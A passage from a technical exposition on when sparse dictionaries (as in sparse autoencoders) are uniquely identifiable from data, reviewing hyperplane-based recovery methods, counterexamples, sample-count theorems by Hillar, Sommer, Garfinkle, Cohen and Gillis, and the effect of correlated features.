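None of the three conditions involves a probability distribution, so the sources may be Gaussian, and they may be correlated. In the example above, features 1 and 2 could be the active pair in 95% of the samples, and each of the other pairs could be active in 1%. The strengths of features 1 and 2 could also rise and fall together, as long as their ratio varies.

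The third condition restricts which features can occur together, since it requires samples for every combination of d − 1 features. It fails if even one feature is never active without another. For example, suppose a feature for Lyon is never active without a feature for France. If a combination includes Lyon but not France, Lyon must be inactive in every sample confined to that combination. Those samples span at most d − 2 dimensions, so no d − 1 of them are linearly independent.

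The atoms may really become ambiguous when some combinations are missing. In the three-dimensional example, suppose that features 1 and 3 never occur together and neither do features 2 and 4. The samples then lie on only four planes: x₃ = 0, x₁ = 0, x₁ = x₂ and x₂ + x₃ = 0. Now consider a different dictionary with the atoms

(1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, −1).

Each of the four planes contains two of these atoms, so this dictionary also explains every sample with at most two active features, however many samples there are. It keeps a₁ and a₃ but replaces a₂ and a₄. Another dictionary keeps a₂ and a₄ instead. The observer needs only one sample with features 1 and 3 active and one with features 2 and 4 active to rule out both dictionaries, barring exact coincidences in the features' strengths.

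Condition 3 also becomes very hard to meet in high dimensions. A sample with exactly d − 1 active features lies on only one of the hyperplanes. If all samples are like this, each hyperplane needs its own d samples, which makes 18 in the example. With d = 768 and m = 4,096, there are more than 10⁸⁵⁰ hyperplanes. Fewer samples are needed when they are sparser, because each then lies on many hyperplanes.

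### Finding planes by voting

Once the hyperplanes are known, linear algebra gives the directions. The hard part is sorting the samples into hyperplanes that are still unknown. One approach starts from a guess and alternates between assigning samples to hyperplanes and refitting the hyperplanes, but it can get stuck in a local minimum and return a wrong answer. Eqlimi and Makkiabadi tried several earlier methods and found that most of them got stuck this way.

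Theis, Georgiev and Cichocki (2004), in *Robust overcomplete matrix recovery for sparse sources using a generalized Hough transform*, avoid guessing by using the Hough transform, a technique for finding lines and other shapes in images. In three dimensions, a plane through the origin has a unit normal

(cos φ sin θ, sin φ sin θ, cos θ),

so two angles describe it. Many planes pass through a given sample x, and their angles form a curve:

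θ = arctan((x₁ cos φ + x₂ sin φ)/x₃) + π/2.

The curves of all samples on the same plane cross at the point that represents that plane. The algorithm divides the range of angles into a grid and, for each sample, adds one to every cell that its curve passes through. The cells with the highest counts give the planes.

Theis and colleagues tested this on a simulated mixture with d = 3, m = 4 and 1,000 samples. At most two features were active at a time, and every pair occurred. They measured the error in A with an index that is zero for a perfect estimate.

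| Data | Grid cells per angle | Error in A |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 360 | 0.040 |
| 1% Gaussian noise added | 180 | 0.12 |
| 80% of samples replaced by outliers | not stated | 0.040 |

Without noise, they also recovered the sources, with signal-to-noise ratios of 36 to 38 decibels. Noise reduced the average ratio to 20 decibels. It also stopped the curves from crossing at exactly one point, so they used a coarser grid to make the crossings fall in the same cell again.

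The method still works with outliers because 200 good samples remain after the replacement, or about 33 for each plane if the pairs are equally common. The curves of these samples still cross at six points, while the curves of the outliers cross all over the grid. The error is 0.040 both with and without outliers, which suggests that it comes from the width of the cells. Eqlimi and Makkiabadi also say that angular resolution limits this method's accuracy.

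The running time grows linearly with the number of samples, and a larger m does not add computation to the voting. The abstract of the later journal version, *Robust sparse component analysis based on a generalized hough transform* (2007), also stresses that the global search avoids local minima. But the grid has one axis for each of the d − 1 angles. With 360 cells per angle, three dimensions require 129,600 cells, and ten dimensions about 10²³. The experiments show that the geometric argument works with imperfect data in three dimensions, but the grid grows too quickly for the method to extend far beyond that.

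### Finding planes by random draws

A grid is unnecessary if the samples themselves propose the planes. Eqlimi, Makkiabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermined Blind Identification via k-Sparse Component Analysis*, use random sample consensus (RANSAC), a standard method for fitting a model to data with many outliers. For k = d − 1, the first stage works as follows:

1. Draw d − 1 samples at random and check that they are linearly independent.
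2. Compute the hyperplane they span and count how many other samples lie within a set distance of it.
3. After many draws, keep the hyperplane with the most samples, refit it to all of them and remove them from the data.
4. Repeat until all C(m, d − 1) hyperplanes are found.

The second stage applies the same search to the normals and returns the atoms.

Eqlimi and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 noiseless samples with d = 3, m = 5 and exactly two active features per sample. The angles between the five true atoms and their estimates added up to 0.000012 degrees on average over 100 trials, and a run took 0.10 seconds. The method of *Estimating the mixing matrix in Sparse Component Analysis (SCA)*, which also handles several active sources at a time, had an error of 0.013 degrees and took 7.33 seconds. A method that adjusts a fixed number of planes had an error of 0.21 degrees and took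 3.31 seconds. When Eqlimi and colleagues added weak Gaussian noise to the inactive features, their method's error grew but stayed below 0.01 degrees.

These are small problems, and the method scales poorly because it relies on random draws. A draw is useful only if all d − 1 samples come from the same hyperplane. With d = 3 and m = 5 there are ten planes, so if they are equally common, one draw in ten succeeds. With d = 10 and m = 20 there are 167,960 hyperplanes, and the chance that nine random samples share one is about 10⁻⁴². Eqlimi and colleagues say that this growth in the number of draws makes the method unsuitable for large problems, and they describe the large-scale case as an open challenge.

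### Nine samples with two dictionaries

In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2018) found a gap in the theorem in the complete case, where there are as many atoms as dimensions (m = d). For m = 3 and k = 2, condition 3 requires three samples on each of three planes, with no two samples parallel. Cohen and Gillis drew nine points that meet this condition but have exactly two valid decompositions.

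An example in whole numbers shows how this can happen. Let the first dictionary be the three coordinate directions, and let the second have the atoms

b₁ = (1, 1, 1), b₂ = (1, 2, −1), b₃ = (1, −1, 2).

The nine samples are the points where a plane of one dictionary meets a plane of the other:

| | Plane of b₁ and b₂ | Plane of b₁ and b₃ | Plane of b₂ and b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | (0, 1, −2) | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
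| x₂ = 0 | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 0, 3) | (1, 0, 1) |
| x₃ = 0 | (2, 3, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Every sample has one zero coordinate, so it is a combination of two coordinate directions. It is also a combination of two of the atoms b₁, b₂ and b₃. For instance, (0, 1, −2) = b₂ − b₁ and (2, 3, 0) = b₁ + b₂. Each row and each column contains three samples, no two of them parallel, so both dictionaries satisfy all the conditions of the theorem, even though they have no atom in common.

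The three samples in the first row lie on a common plane, but not every explanation has to include that plane. The second dictionary accounts for these samples with three different planes.

Cohen and Gillis extend the construction to any number of atoms m ≥ 3 with k = m − 1. They choose two random dictionaries and place m − 2 samples where each hyperplane from one intersects each hyperplane from the other. This gives m³ − 2m² samples that fit both dictionaries. For m = 4, there are 32 samples, with eight on each hyperplane, although the original theorem requires only four.

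### How many samples repair the theorem

Cohen and Gillis repair the result by counting how many samples on one hyperplane a rival dictionary could explain without using that hyperplane. Suppose p samples lie on a true hyperplane and any m − 1 of them are linearly independent. If none of the rival dictionary's m hyperplanes is the true one, each contains at most m − 2 of the p samples, because any m − 1 of the samples span the true hyperplane.

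In the rival's codes, every sample has at least m − k zeros. A zero for a feature means that the sample lies on the hyperplane spanned by the other atoms, so each sample lies on at least m − k of the rival's hyperplanes. Counting the pairs of samples and rival hyperplanes in both ways gives

(m − k) p ≤ m(m − 2).

If p exceeds m(m − 2)/(m − k), no such rival exists, so the hyperplane must appear in every valid decomposition. When this holds for all m hyperplanes, the dictionary is identifiable, because each atom lies along the line where m − 1 of the hyperplanes meet.

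For m = 3 and k = 2 this requires four samples per plane instead of three, or 12 in total. In general, each sample can count towards m − k hyperplanes, so the total is of the order of

m³/(m − k)².

The formula requires far fewer samples than earlier bounds when the codes have many zeros. For m = 20 and k = 10, it gives 37 samples per hyperplane and 74 in total, if the samples are spread evenly. An older condition by Aharon and colleagues, which Cohen and Gillis quote, requires k + 1 samples for each of the C(m, k) possible supports, or about two million in total. If a fixed share of each code is zero, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to m, and is about 100 per feature when that share is 10%.

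For k = m − 1, the bound and the number of samples in the counterexample are both of order m³, so no general guarantee for that case can be of lower order. Identifying the hyperplanes one after another can still improve the constant. In three dimensions, suppose one true plane contains four samples. Any other plane can contain at most one of them, so three other planes cannot cover all four. Any alternative set of three planes that covers the samples must therefore include the true plane. If three more samples lie on a second true plane, the alternative set has only two planes left to cover them, so it must include the second plane too. The last plane then needs only two samples.

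Nine samples are therefore enough if they are divided four, three and two and none of the later samples lies on a plane already identified. They may not be enough if they are divided three, three and three. Adding the sample (0, 1, 1) to the table above would remove the ambiguity, because it has a zero coordinate but lies on none of the planes of b₁, b₂ and b₃.

Cohen and Gillis note that three samples per plane are also enough in this small case if all activations must be nonnegative. The possible samples then lie between the atoms, like points on the sides of a triangle with the atoms at its corners. If three points on a straight line all lie on a triangle's sides, one side contains all three.

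### Why random data escape the counterexample

Three rival planes can cover the nine samples only through exact coincidences. Each rival plane can contain at most one of the three samples on each true plane, so to cover all nine, each must contain exactly one from every true plane. Suppose a rival plane contains (0, 1, −2) and (1, 0, 3). It also passes through the origin, so it meets the plane x₃ = 0 in the line with direction (2, 3, 0). Its third sample must lie on that line, which means that the sample's two strengths must be in the ratio 2:3. If the strengths are drawn separately for each sample from a continuous distribution, the probability of getting this exact ratio is zero. Three samples per plane are then enough with probability one.

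Cohen and Gillis therefore consider the failure unlikely in practice. They require more samples because their guarantee holds for every data set, even one arranged by an adversary. The guarantee assumes exact data, however. With noise, a rival plane only has to pass close to its three samples, and the probability of that is no longer zero.

In the overcomplete case the same kind of worst-case guarantee becomes much more expensive, because a rival dictionary has C(m, d − 1) hyperplanes instead of m. If every sample has d − 1 active features, the counting argument requires

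(d − 2) C(m, d − 1) + 1

samples on each hyperplane. For four atoms in three dimensions, that is seven samples on each of six planes, or 42 instead of the 18 in the original theorem. For 20 atoms in ten dimensions, it is more than 1.3 million samples on each of 167,960 hyperplanes.

Cohen and Gillis point out that an observer may not have to identify every hyperplane. For four atoms in three dimensions, they suggest that four well-chosen planes are enough if each atom lies on two of them. This works only if the observer also has a few samples from the remaining pairs to choose among the dictionaries that fit. In the example with missing pairs, each atom lies on two of the planes x₃ = 0, x₁ = 0, x₁ = x₂ and x₂ + x₃ = 0, but samples on those planes alone fit three different dictionaries.

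## How much data makes an overcomplete dictionary unique

In three dimensions, planes can meet along lines that are not atoms, and the rival dictionaries in the last example use such lines as atoms.

This cannot happen if spark(A) > 2k, the condition that makes every k-sparse code unique for a known dictionary. A vector in the subspaces of two supports has a k-sparse code on each. The two codes must be the same, so only features in both supports can be active. The subspaces therefore intersect exactly in the span of the atoms the supports share.

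This condition limits k, the number of active features, to at most d/2 unless all m atoms are linearly independent, while the hyperplane theorems allow up to d − 1. Under this condition, theorems published between 2006 and 2019 give numbers of samples that are enough to determine both the atoms and the codes.

### Conditions on the rival solution

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved an early theorem of this kind in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries, and a practical way to retrieve them* (2006). Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, list its conditions on the codes:

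1. Every code has exactly k active features.
2. Each of the C(m, k) possible supports occurs in at least k + 1 samples.
3. Any k + 1 codes with the same support span k dimensions.
4. Any k + 1 codes that do not all have the same support span k + 1 dimensions.

Condition 4 excludes degenerate data by ensuring that k + 1 samples lie in a k-dimensional subspace only if they share a support. An observer can therefore tell which samples share one. The nine samples with two dictionaries violate this condition because (0, 1, −2), (1, 0, 3) and (2, 3, 0) all lie in the plane spanned by b₁ and b₂, even though they come from three different pairs of coordinate directions.

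The theorem also requires the rival dictionary B and its codes to meet the same conditions, including spark(B) > 2k. Each rival support then has at least k + 1 samples, all lying in a k-dimensional subspace. These samples must share a true support, so every rival subspace is also one of the true subspaces.

A training algorithm has no practical way to meet the requirement that its dictionary's spark stay above 2k, since even checking the spark is NP-hard. Cohen and Gillis consider the non-degeneracy requirement harmless in practice but object that it nearly assumes uniqueness from the start.

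### One active feature per sample

Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires only that the rival dictionary has m atoms and k-sparse codes. For k = 1 the proof is short, and m samples are enough, one for each feature. Let these samples be the atoms a₁, …, a_m themselves. If B explains each of them with at most one active feature, then for every i there are a number cᵢ and a rival atom with index π(i) such that

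aᵢ = cᵢ b_π(i).

Because spark(A) > 2, no true atom is zero and no two are parallel. Every cᵢ is therefore nonzero. Two different features i and j cannot have π(i) = π(j), because aᵢ and aⱼ would then be multiples of the same rival atom and so parallel. Each dictionary has m atoms, so π is a reordering, and every rival atom is a rescaled true atom.

The codes then agree too, up to the same reordering and rescaling, because k-sparse codes are unique once the dictionary is known.

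### Sorting samples into rival supports

For larger k, Hillar and Sommer prove that there is a set of

N = k C(m, k)²

codes that makes every dictionary with spark(A) > 2k identifiable. Each support gets k C(m, k) of these codes, with strengths chosen so that any k of them are linearly independent. Strengths of the form (t, t², …, tᵏ), with a different nonzero t for each code, have this property. One set of codes works for every such dictionary, so nobody needs to know the dictionary when choosing them.

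With m = 6 and k = 2, there are 15 supports and 30 samples on each, or 450 in total. Take the 30 samples built from features 1 and 2. A rival dictionary represents each of them with some pair of its own atoms. It has only 15 pairs, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two of the samples share a pair. These two samples are linearly independent, so they span the plane of a₁ and a₂. They also lie in the span of the shared pair, which has at most two dimensions, so that span is the same plane.

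The same argument works for general k. For each true support S, at least k samples share a single rival support π(S), so the atoms in S and π(S) must span the same subspace.

### From matched planes to matched atoms

Matching subspaces is not enough to match atoms, because many pairs of vectors span the same plane. Hillar and Sommer use a combinatorial lemma to get from matched subspaces to matched atoms. Any k + 1 atoms of the true dictionary are linearly independent, so its different supports span different subspaces and match different supports in the alternative dictionary. Both dictionaries have the same number of supports, so every support in the alternative dictionary is matched to one in the true dictionary.

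For k = 2, the plane of the rival atoms b₁ and b₂ and the plane of b₁ and b₃ are different true planes that meet along the line through b₁. Two different true planes meet in a line only if their pairs share a feature, and that line then contains the shared feature's atom. So b₁ is a multiple of a true atom, and the same argument applies to the other rival atoms. No two rival atoms are parallel, because every rival pair spans a plane, so each is a multiple of a different true atom.

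For larger k, the lemma's proof uses two sets of k rival atoms that share k − 1 atoms. The subspaces spanned by the two sets intersect in the span of the shared atoms, which must also be the span of k − 1 true atoms. Repeating this step lowers the dimension by one each time, until only lines remain.

### Random strengths

The pigeonhole step allows for a rival dictionary that scatters the samples from each support as widely as possible. When strengths are random, such scattering has probability zero. Hillar and Sommer fix a dictionary with spark(A) > 2k and draw k + 1 codes for each support, with independent strengths between 0 and 1. With probability one, any k + 1 linearly dependent samples then share a support, so condition 4 of the 2006 theorem follows from the randomness.

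The samples on one rival support lie in a subspace of at most k dimensions, so if there are more than k of them, they all share a true support. Each true support has only k + 1 samples, so no rival support can have more. There are (k + 1) C(m, k) samples and C(m, k) rival supports, so each rival support must have exactly k + 1 samples, all from a single true support. The subspaces therefore match, and the atoms follow from the lemma. For m = 6 and k = 2, three samples per pair of atoms are enough, or 45 in total.

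These 45 samples include exactly three from each pair. If the supports are random as well, some pairs will occur less often than others. Hillar and Sommer estimate that (k + 1) C(m, k)/β samples are then enough with probability at least 1 − β. Their derivation treats every way of dividing the samples among the supports as equally likely, which is not true of independent draws, and the estimate can be too high or too low. With six features and β = 0.05, it gives 900 samples, although about 145 are enough for each pair to occur at least three times. With 4,096 features, k = 2 and β = 0.2, it gives an average of 15 samples per pair, but about 330 of the 8.4 million pairs would occur fewer than three times.

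### Supports that isolate each feature

All these theorems require every combination of k features to occur. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, remove that requirement. They need only a family of supports with two properties:

- **Regularity:** every feature belongs to the same number r of supports in the family.
- **The singleton intersection property:** for each feature, the supports in the family that contain it have only that feature in common.

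One such family consists of every run of k neighbours when the m features are arranged in a circle. This gives m supports instead of C(m, k). For six features and k = 2, the supports are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5}, {5, 6} and {6, 1}. The first two supports share only feature 2.

If m = k², the features can be arranged in a k × k square, whose rows and columns form an even smaller family of supports. Each feature is the only one shared by its row and column. For nine features and k = 3, this family contains six of the 84 possible supports.

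The circle of six features shows why the two properties are enough. Suppose there are 16 samples from each neighbouring pair, any two of them linearly independent. A rival dictionary with six atoms has only 15 pairs, so it must represent at least two of the 16 samples with the same pair. Those two samples span the true pair's plane, so the rival pair spans it too. Each of the six true planes is therefore spanned by a different rival pair.

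Those six pairs have 12 places, so each rival atom appears in two pairs on average. None can appear in three, because no three of the true planes share a line, so each appears in exactly two. Each rival atom therefore lies on two true planes. These must belong to neighbouring pairs, such as {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so the rival atom lies along the true atom they share. Two rival atoms cannot lie along the same true atom, because a plane containing that atom would then match a pair of parallel rival atoms, which cannot span a plane.

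The count works because the rival dictionary has exactly six atoms. If it had more, some might fill fewer than two places, and the theorem could guarantee only some of the true atoms.

The ambiguous example in three dimensions also has its supports in a circle: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. They have the singleton intersection property, but three dictionaries fit the data because the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} together use four atoms, which cannot be linearly independent in three dimensions. With four independent atoms in four dimensions, seven samples on each of the same four pairs would identify the dictionary.

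### A weaker condition than spark

The proof uses the linear independence of atoms only for supports in the family, so Garfinkle and Hillar replace spark(A) > 2k with the condition that the atoms in the union of any two supports in the family are linearly independent.

Their example has six atoms in five dimensions. The first five are the coordinate directions, and the sixth is

a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅ = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1).

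Four of these atoms are linearly dependent, so the spark is 4 and some 2-sparse codes are ambiguous. For instance, a₁ + a₃ = a₆ − a₅. But no two neighbouring pairs on the circle combine to give features 1, 3, 5 and 6, so the weaker condition still holds. Enough samples from neighbouring pairs therefore identify all six atoms.

The weaker condition also takes much less computation to check. A family of m supports requires only m(m − 1)/2 tests of linear independence. For 4,096 features that is about 8.4 million tests, compared with about 10¹⁷⁰ for the spark when k = 40.

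### Error in the recovered atoms

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also covers noisy data. Suppose a rival dictionary with m atoms and k-sparse codes reproduces every noise-free sample As to within a distance ε. After suitable reordering and rescaling of the rival atoms,

‖aⱼ − bⱼ‖ ≤ C₁ε for every feature j, provided that ε < L₂(A)/C₁.

If the noise has length at most η and the rival dictionary fits the noisy samples to within η, then ε is at most 2η. The theorem uses four quantities:

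- **Lₖ(M)** is the smallest singular value of any k columns of a matrix M, divided by √k. For unit atoms, L₂(A) = √((1 − μ)/2), where μ is the coherence.
- **ξ** measures how close a group of subspaces come to overlapping beyond their common part. Put the subspaces in some order, and let θᵢ be the angle between the i-th subspace and the intersection of all later ones, leaving out the part they share. Then ξ² = 1 − sin²θ₁ sin²θ₂ ⋯, using the order that makes ξ smallest. It is 0 if all the angles are right angles and approaches 1 as an angle closes.
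- **C₂** = (r + 1) max‖aⱼ‖ / (1 − ξ), where ξ is the largest value for any r + 1 subspaces in the family.
- **C₁** is C₂ divided by the smallest Lₖ(X_S) for any support S in the family, where the columns of X_S are the noise-free samples from S.

The bound on the error is proportional to ε, which Garfinkle and Hillar describe as essentially the best possible rate, but C₁ can be large. In an example with six unit atoms, the supports are neighbouring pairs and all samples are scaled to unit length. Here r = 2, so C₂ is at least 3. Each plane contains at least 16 samples, so two of them point at most 11.25 degrees apart, ignoring sign. L₂(X_S) is therefore at most 0.098, and C₁ is at least 30.6. To guarantee that every atom is recovered to within 0.1, or about 6 degrees, the noise must be below 0.17% of the length of a sample.

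More features make this worse, because the pigeonhole step then needs more samples on each plane, and some of those samples must be almost parallel. For 4,096 features and k = 2, the same calculation gives a C₁ of at least 16 million. The theorem proves that the recovered atoms are stable, but it guarantees nothing for a dictionary of that size at realistic noise levels.

Garfinkle (2020) extends the discussion of these results in a thesis, *A Tale of Two Dictionary Learning Problems*, and mentions that the size of C₁ was a concern in peer review. Simulations using small random dictionaries with a third more atoms than dimensions suggested reasonable values of C₂ that varied less as m grew. These simulations do not address near-parallel samples, which affect C₁ through its denominator.

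The codes are stable as well if spark(A) > 2k and ε < L₂ₖ(A)/C₁. For a sample with code s, the absolute errors in the activations add up to at most

ε (1 + C₁‖s‖₁) / (L₂ₖ(A) − C₁ε),

where ‖s‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. The weaker condition on pairs of supports is not enough here, because it allows some codes to be ambiguous even without noise.

### How the sample counts compare

For m = 6 and k = 2, the theorems give these counts:

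| Guarantee | Supports that must occur | Samples per support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, chosen strengths | 15 | k C(m, k) = 30 | 450 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, all pairs | 15 | (k − 1) C(m, k) + 1 = 16 | 240 |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, neighbouring pairs | 6 | (k − 1) C(m, k) + 1 = 16 | 96 |
| Hillar and Sommer, random strengths | 15 | k + 1 = 3 | 45 |

The factor C(m, k) appears twice, once as the number of true supports that must occur and once as the number of rival supports over which the samples from one true support might be scattered. The count of 450 includes both factors. The singleton intersection property removes the first and random strengths remove the second, but neither paper removes both.

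The remaining factor is enormous for large dictionaries. With m = 4,096 features and k = 40, the result for neighbouring supports requires about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ samples, and the result for random strengths requires about 10⁹⁸. If k stays fixed, the required number of samples grows only as a power of m, but the exponent increases with k.

All these counts come from sufficient conditions, so far less data may be enough. For example, with m = 20 and k = 10, Cohen and Gillis's result for complete dictionaries gives 74 samples, while the formula for neighbouring supports gives 33 million.

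Comparing the number of unknowns and equations gives a rough idea of the minimum. Each atom has d − 1 unknown numbers once its length is fixed. Each sample provides d equations but adds k unknown strengths, so it contributes d − k. The number of samples should therefore be at least about

m(d − 1)/(d − k).

The estimate is nine samples for six atoms in four dimensions with k = 2, and about 4,300 for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions with k = 40. The true requirement could lie anywhere between this estimate and the far larger counts above.

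In 2019, Garfinkle and Hillar described the number of samples needed for uniqueness as an open problem. They cited the computational hardness of dictionary learning as a reason to doubt that a practical number is always enough, but hardness is only indirect evidence about uniqueness.

Garfinkle suggests two ways to lower the counts. One uses the fact that different true supports cannot match the same rival support, so each match leaves one fewer rival. For the six neighbouring pairs, this would reduce the total from 96 to 81 if both features are active in every sample.

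The other approach accepts a small chance of failure. If a rival dictionary assigns samples to its supports at random, two samples from the same pair will probably share a support long before that pair has 16 samples. With ten samples per pair, Garfinkle's formula gives a 99% chance of success for all six pairs. But the formula assumes that every possible assignment is equally likely, which may not hold for a dictionary fitted to data.

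Hillar and Sommer conclude from experiments that moderately compressed data require fewer samples than their bounds. In one experiment they describe, a random matrix compressed 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half as many numbers. Sparse coding of the compressed patches produced atoms that looked random, but correlating the resulting codes with the original patches revealed the small striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The codes had therefore survived an unknown compression, as the theorem would predict with enough data.

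The counts in the table also assume that the rival dictionary uses at most k atoms for every sample. Many training methods instead penalise the average number of active features, which allows more than k in some samples in exchange for fewer in others. Garfinkle and Hillar extend their theorem to solutions with the smallest possible average. For the six neighbouring pairs, the extended theorem requires 88 samples per pair instead of 16, or 528 in total.

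### What "almost every dataset" means

The 450 chosen codes work for every dictionary with spark(A) > 2k, while a set of 45 random codes works for almost every dictionary but may fail for a few. Hillar and Sommer illustrate the difference with two numbers A and a between 0 and 1, where A stands for the dictionary, a stands for the codes, and recovery fails only if they are equal. For any given A, a random a works with probability one. A random a also works for almost every A, but no single a works for every A, because A might equal a.

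Garfinkle and Hillar prove a similar statement about entire datasets. Suppose d is at least the smaller of 2k and m, the supports form a regular family with the singleton intersection property, and each support has (k − 1) C(m, k) + 1 samples. They construct a polynomial in the entries of A and the strengths. Whenever this polynomial is nonzero, the data determine the dictionary and codes stably. Because a polynomial that is nonzero somewhere is zero only on a set of zero volume, almost every choice of dictionary and strengths gives an identifiable dataset.

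Garfinkle and Hillar apply this to entries and strengths drawn independently from continuous distributions. The draws need not be independent, because a set of zero volume has probability zero under any joint probability density. The strengths may therefore be correlated, as in the hyperplane theorems.

The theorem fixes the supports in advance, so "almost every" does not apply to them and does not help with features that always occur together. It also does not cover strengths limited to special values. For example, if every feature is either on or off, all samples with the same k active features are identical, so collecting more of them never provides the k independent samples that the proof needs.

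The polynomial also gives no minimum tolerance for noise. Every dataset outside the exceptional set tolerates some error, but the amount approaches zero as datasets get closer to that set. A dictionary can therefore be identifiable from exact data but impossible to recover from measurements with ordinary noise.

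## Which correlations sparsity tolerates

Two features can depend on each other in three ways, and sparsity handles each of them differently.

- **Strengths:** when both features are active, the strength of one may predict the strength of the other.
- **Frequencies:** the features may be active together more or less often than chance would predict, although each also occurs without the other.
- **Strict rules:** some combinations may never occur. For example, one feature may never be active without another.

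The theorem of Nelson and colleagues on when two SAEs must agree has one condition on feature strengths and another on supports, the sets of features present in each sample. The support condition has two parts. For each feature, two random samples must have some chance of sharing that feature and no other. For any two features, there must also be some chance that one sample contains the first, another contains the second, and the samples have no feature in common. These probabilities only need to be above zero, so the condition limits which combinations of features can be missing but not how often the others occur.

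### Strengths that depend on each other

The codes that Hillar and Sommer chose for their theorem are an extreme case of dependent strengths. With two active features, the strengths are t and t², so each determines the other. If t is uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation between the strengths is 0.97. The codes still identify the dictionary because the ratio of the strengths is t. Two samples with different values of t are therefore not parallel, so they span the plane of the two atoms.

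Linear relations between strengths make features harder to identify. If one feature is always twice as strong as another when both are active, all samples from that pair lie on a line, and the plane of the two atoms can't be recovered from them. With three active features, the relation s₁ + s₂ = s₃ causes the same problem, even though no two strengths have a fixed ratio. Peng and colleagues require that the strengths on each support not all satisfy one of a finite list of linear equations. The strengths (t, t²) meet this condition. They fail the stricter condition of Nelson and colleagues, which requires the strengths to fill a region of positive volume, but whose theorem also allows reconstruction errors.

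When on/off features are linearly related, sparsity can favour a dictionary that shares no atom with the true one. Suppose six features are arranged in a circle and each sample activates one neighbouring pair. If every active feature has strength 1, the data contain only six different vectors: a₁ + a₂, a₂ + a₃, …, a₆ + a₁. A dictionary with these six sums as its atoms explains every sample with one active feature instead of two.

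ICA fails much earlier, since strengths with a correlation of 0.97 already violate its assumptions. Versions of ICA that allow dependent sources need other information. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* uses several data sets in which the same sources are rescaled differently. Its worst-case theorem requires 126 such data sets for six sources, although fewer are often enough in practice. For nonlinear mixtures, earlier guarantees failed if any sources were dependent. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) restores the guarantee for the sources that are independent.

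### A correlation of 0.85

The six-atom dictionary of Garfinkle and Hillar, with five coordinate directions and a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅, shows what happens when features are active together unusually often. Each sample has one neighbouring pair of features active, with strengths that vary continuously. Suppose the pairs have these frequencies:

| Active pairs | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 3/10 each |
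| {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 1} | 1/30 each |

Each feature is then active in 3/10 + 1/30 = 1/3 of the samples. If features 1 and 2 were independent, they would be active together in 1/9 of the samples instead of 3/10. The correlation between their on/off states is

(3/10 − 1/9) / (1/3 · 2/3) = 0.85.

Features 2 and 3 have a correlation of −0.35, and features 1 and 3, which are never active together, have one of −0.5.

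The dictionary is still identifiable. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem requires 16 samples from each neighbouring pair, no two of them parallel, so the frequencies of the pairs affect only how many samples it takes to collect these. A rare pair occurs 16 times in 480 samples on average, and it takes about 770 samples to have a 95% chance that all three rare pairs occur that often. If all six pairs were equally common, about 160 samples would give the same chance.

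In this example the observer needs far fewer rare samples than the theorem requires. Once each common pair has 16 samples, any rival dictionary must have two atoms in each of the three common planes, because these planes meet only at the origin. A sample p·a₄ + q·a₅ lies in none of these planes, so in the rival dictionary it must combine one atom from each of two planes. The only linear relation between the planes is a₁ + a₃ + a₅ − a₆ = 0, which gives no other way to write the sample as a sum of vectors from two planes. The rival must therefore contain a₄ and a₅.

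A sample from {6, 1} can be split in two ways. The false split requires an atom whose direction changes with the ratio of the strengths, so two samples rule it out and determine a₆ and a₁. A single sample from {2, 3} then determines the last two atoms. Four rare samples are therefore enough, rather than 48, and about 150 samples in total give a 95% chance of getting those four.

Identifying the features takes more samples as the correlation approaches 1. If each rare pair has frequency ε and each common pair 1/3 − ε, the correlation between features 1 and 2 is 1 − 4.5ε. At a correlation of 0.99, each rare pair occurs once in 450 samples on average, so seeing it 16 times takes about 7,200 samples. The features are identifiable at any correlation below 1, but fitting the rare pairs does little to reduce the average error that a training method might minimise, because they make up only 0.7%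 of the samples at a correlation of 0.99.

A correlation of 0.85 is already too high for the ICA theorems. If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the activations of features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.57. The one exception is when each active feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of everything else. The activations are then mean independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the expected value of another, however often the features occur together. In that case, the result of Ribot and colleagues can apply when A is square. This exception doesn't cover most SAEs, because their activations are nonnegative.

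Trained SAEs can also cope with some correlation. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on two features at right angles. The first was active in 25% of samples, and the second in 20% of the samples that contained the first and 10% of the others. An SAE with enough latents for both features learned the true ones, as it did when the 20% and 10% rates were swapped. The test was mild, with correlations of only 0.13 and −0.11.

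### When the rare pairs disappear

The six-atom example also shows what is lost when a rare pair never occurs at all:

| Rare pairs that occur | What the data determine |
|---|---|
| {2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 1} | All six atoms |
| {2, 3}, {4, 5} | a₂, a₃, a₄ and a₅; a₁ up to a multiple of a₂; a₆ up to a multiple of a₅ |
| {2, 3} | a₂ and a₃; a₁ up to a multiple of a₂; a₄ up to a multiple of a₃; the plane of a₅ and a₆ |
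| None | Three planes |

In the last row, features 1 and 2 always occur together, as do 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, so the correlation within each pair is exactly 1. Any two directions that span the plane of a₁ and a₂ can replace those atoms, and more samples cannot be used to tell which pair is the original.

The same reasoning works for other dictionaries. Suppose there are enough samples to determine the span of every support that occurs, and any group of these spans intersects only in the span of the atoms they share. Then intersecting the spans of all supports that contain a given feature gives the span of that feature and any others that are always active whenever the given feature is. The singleton intersection property means that there are no such other features, so each intersection is a line.

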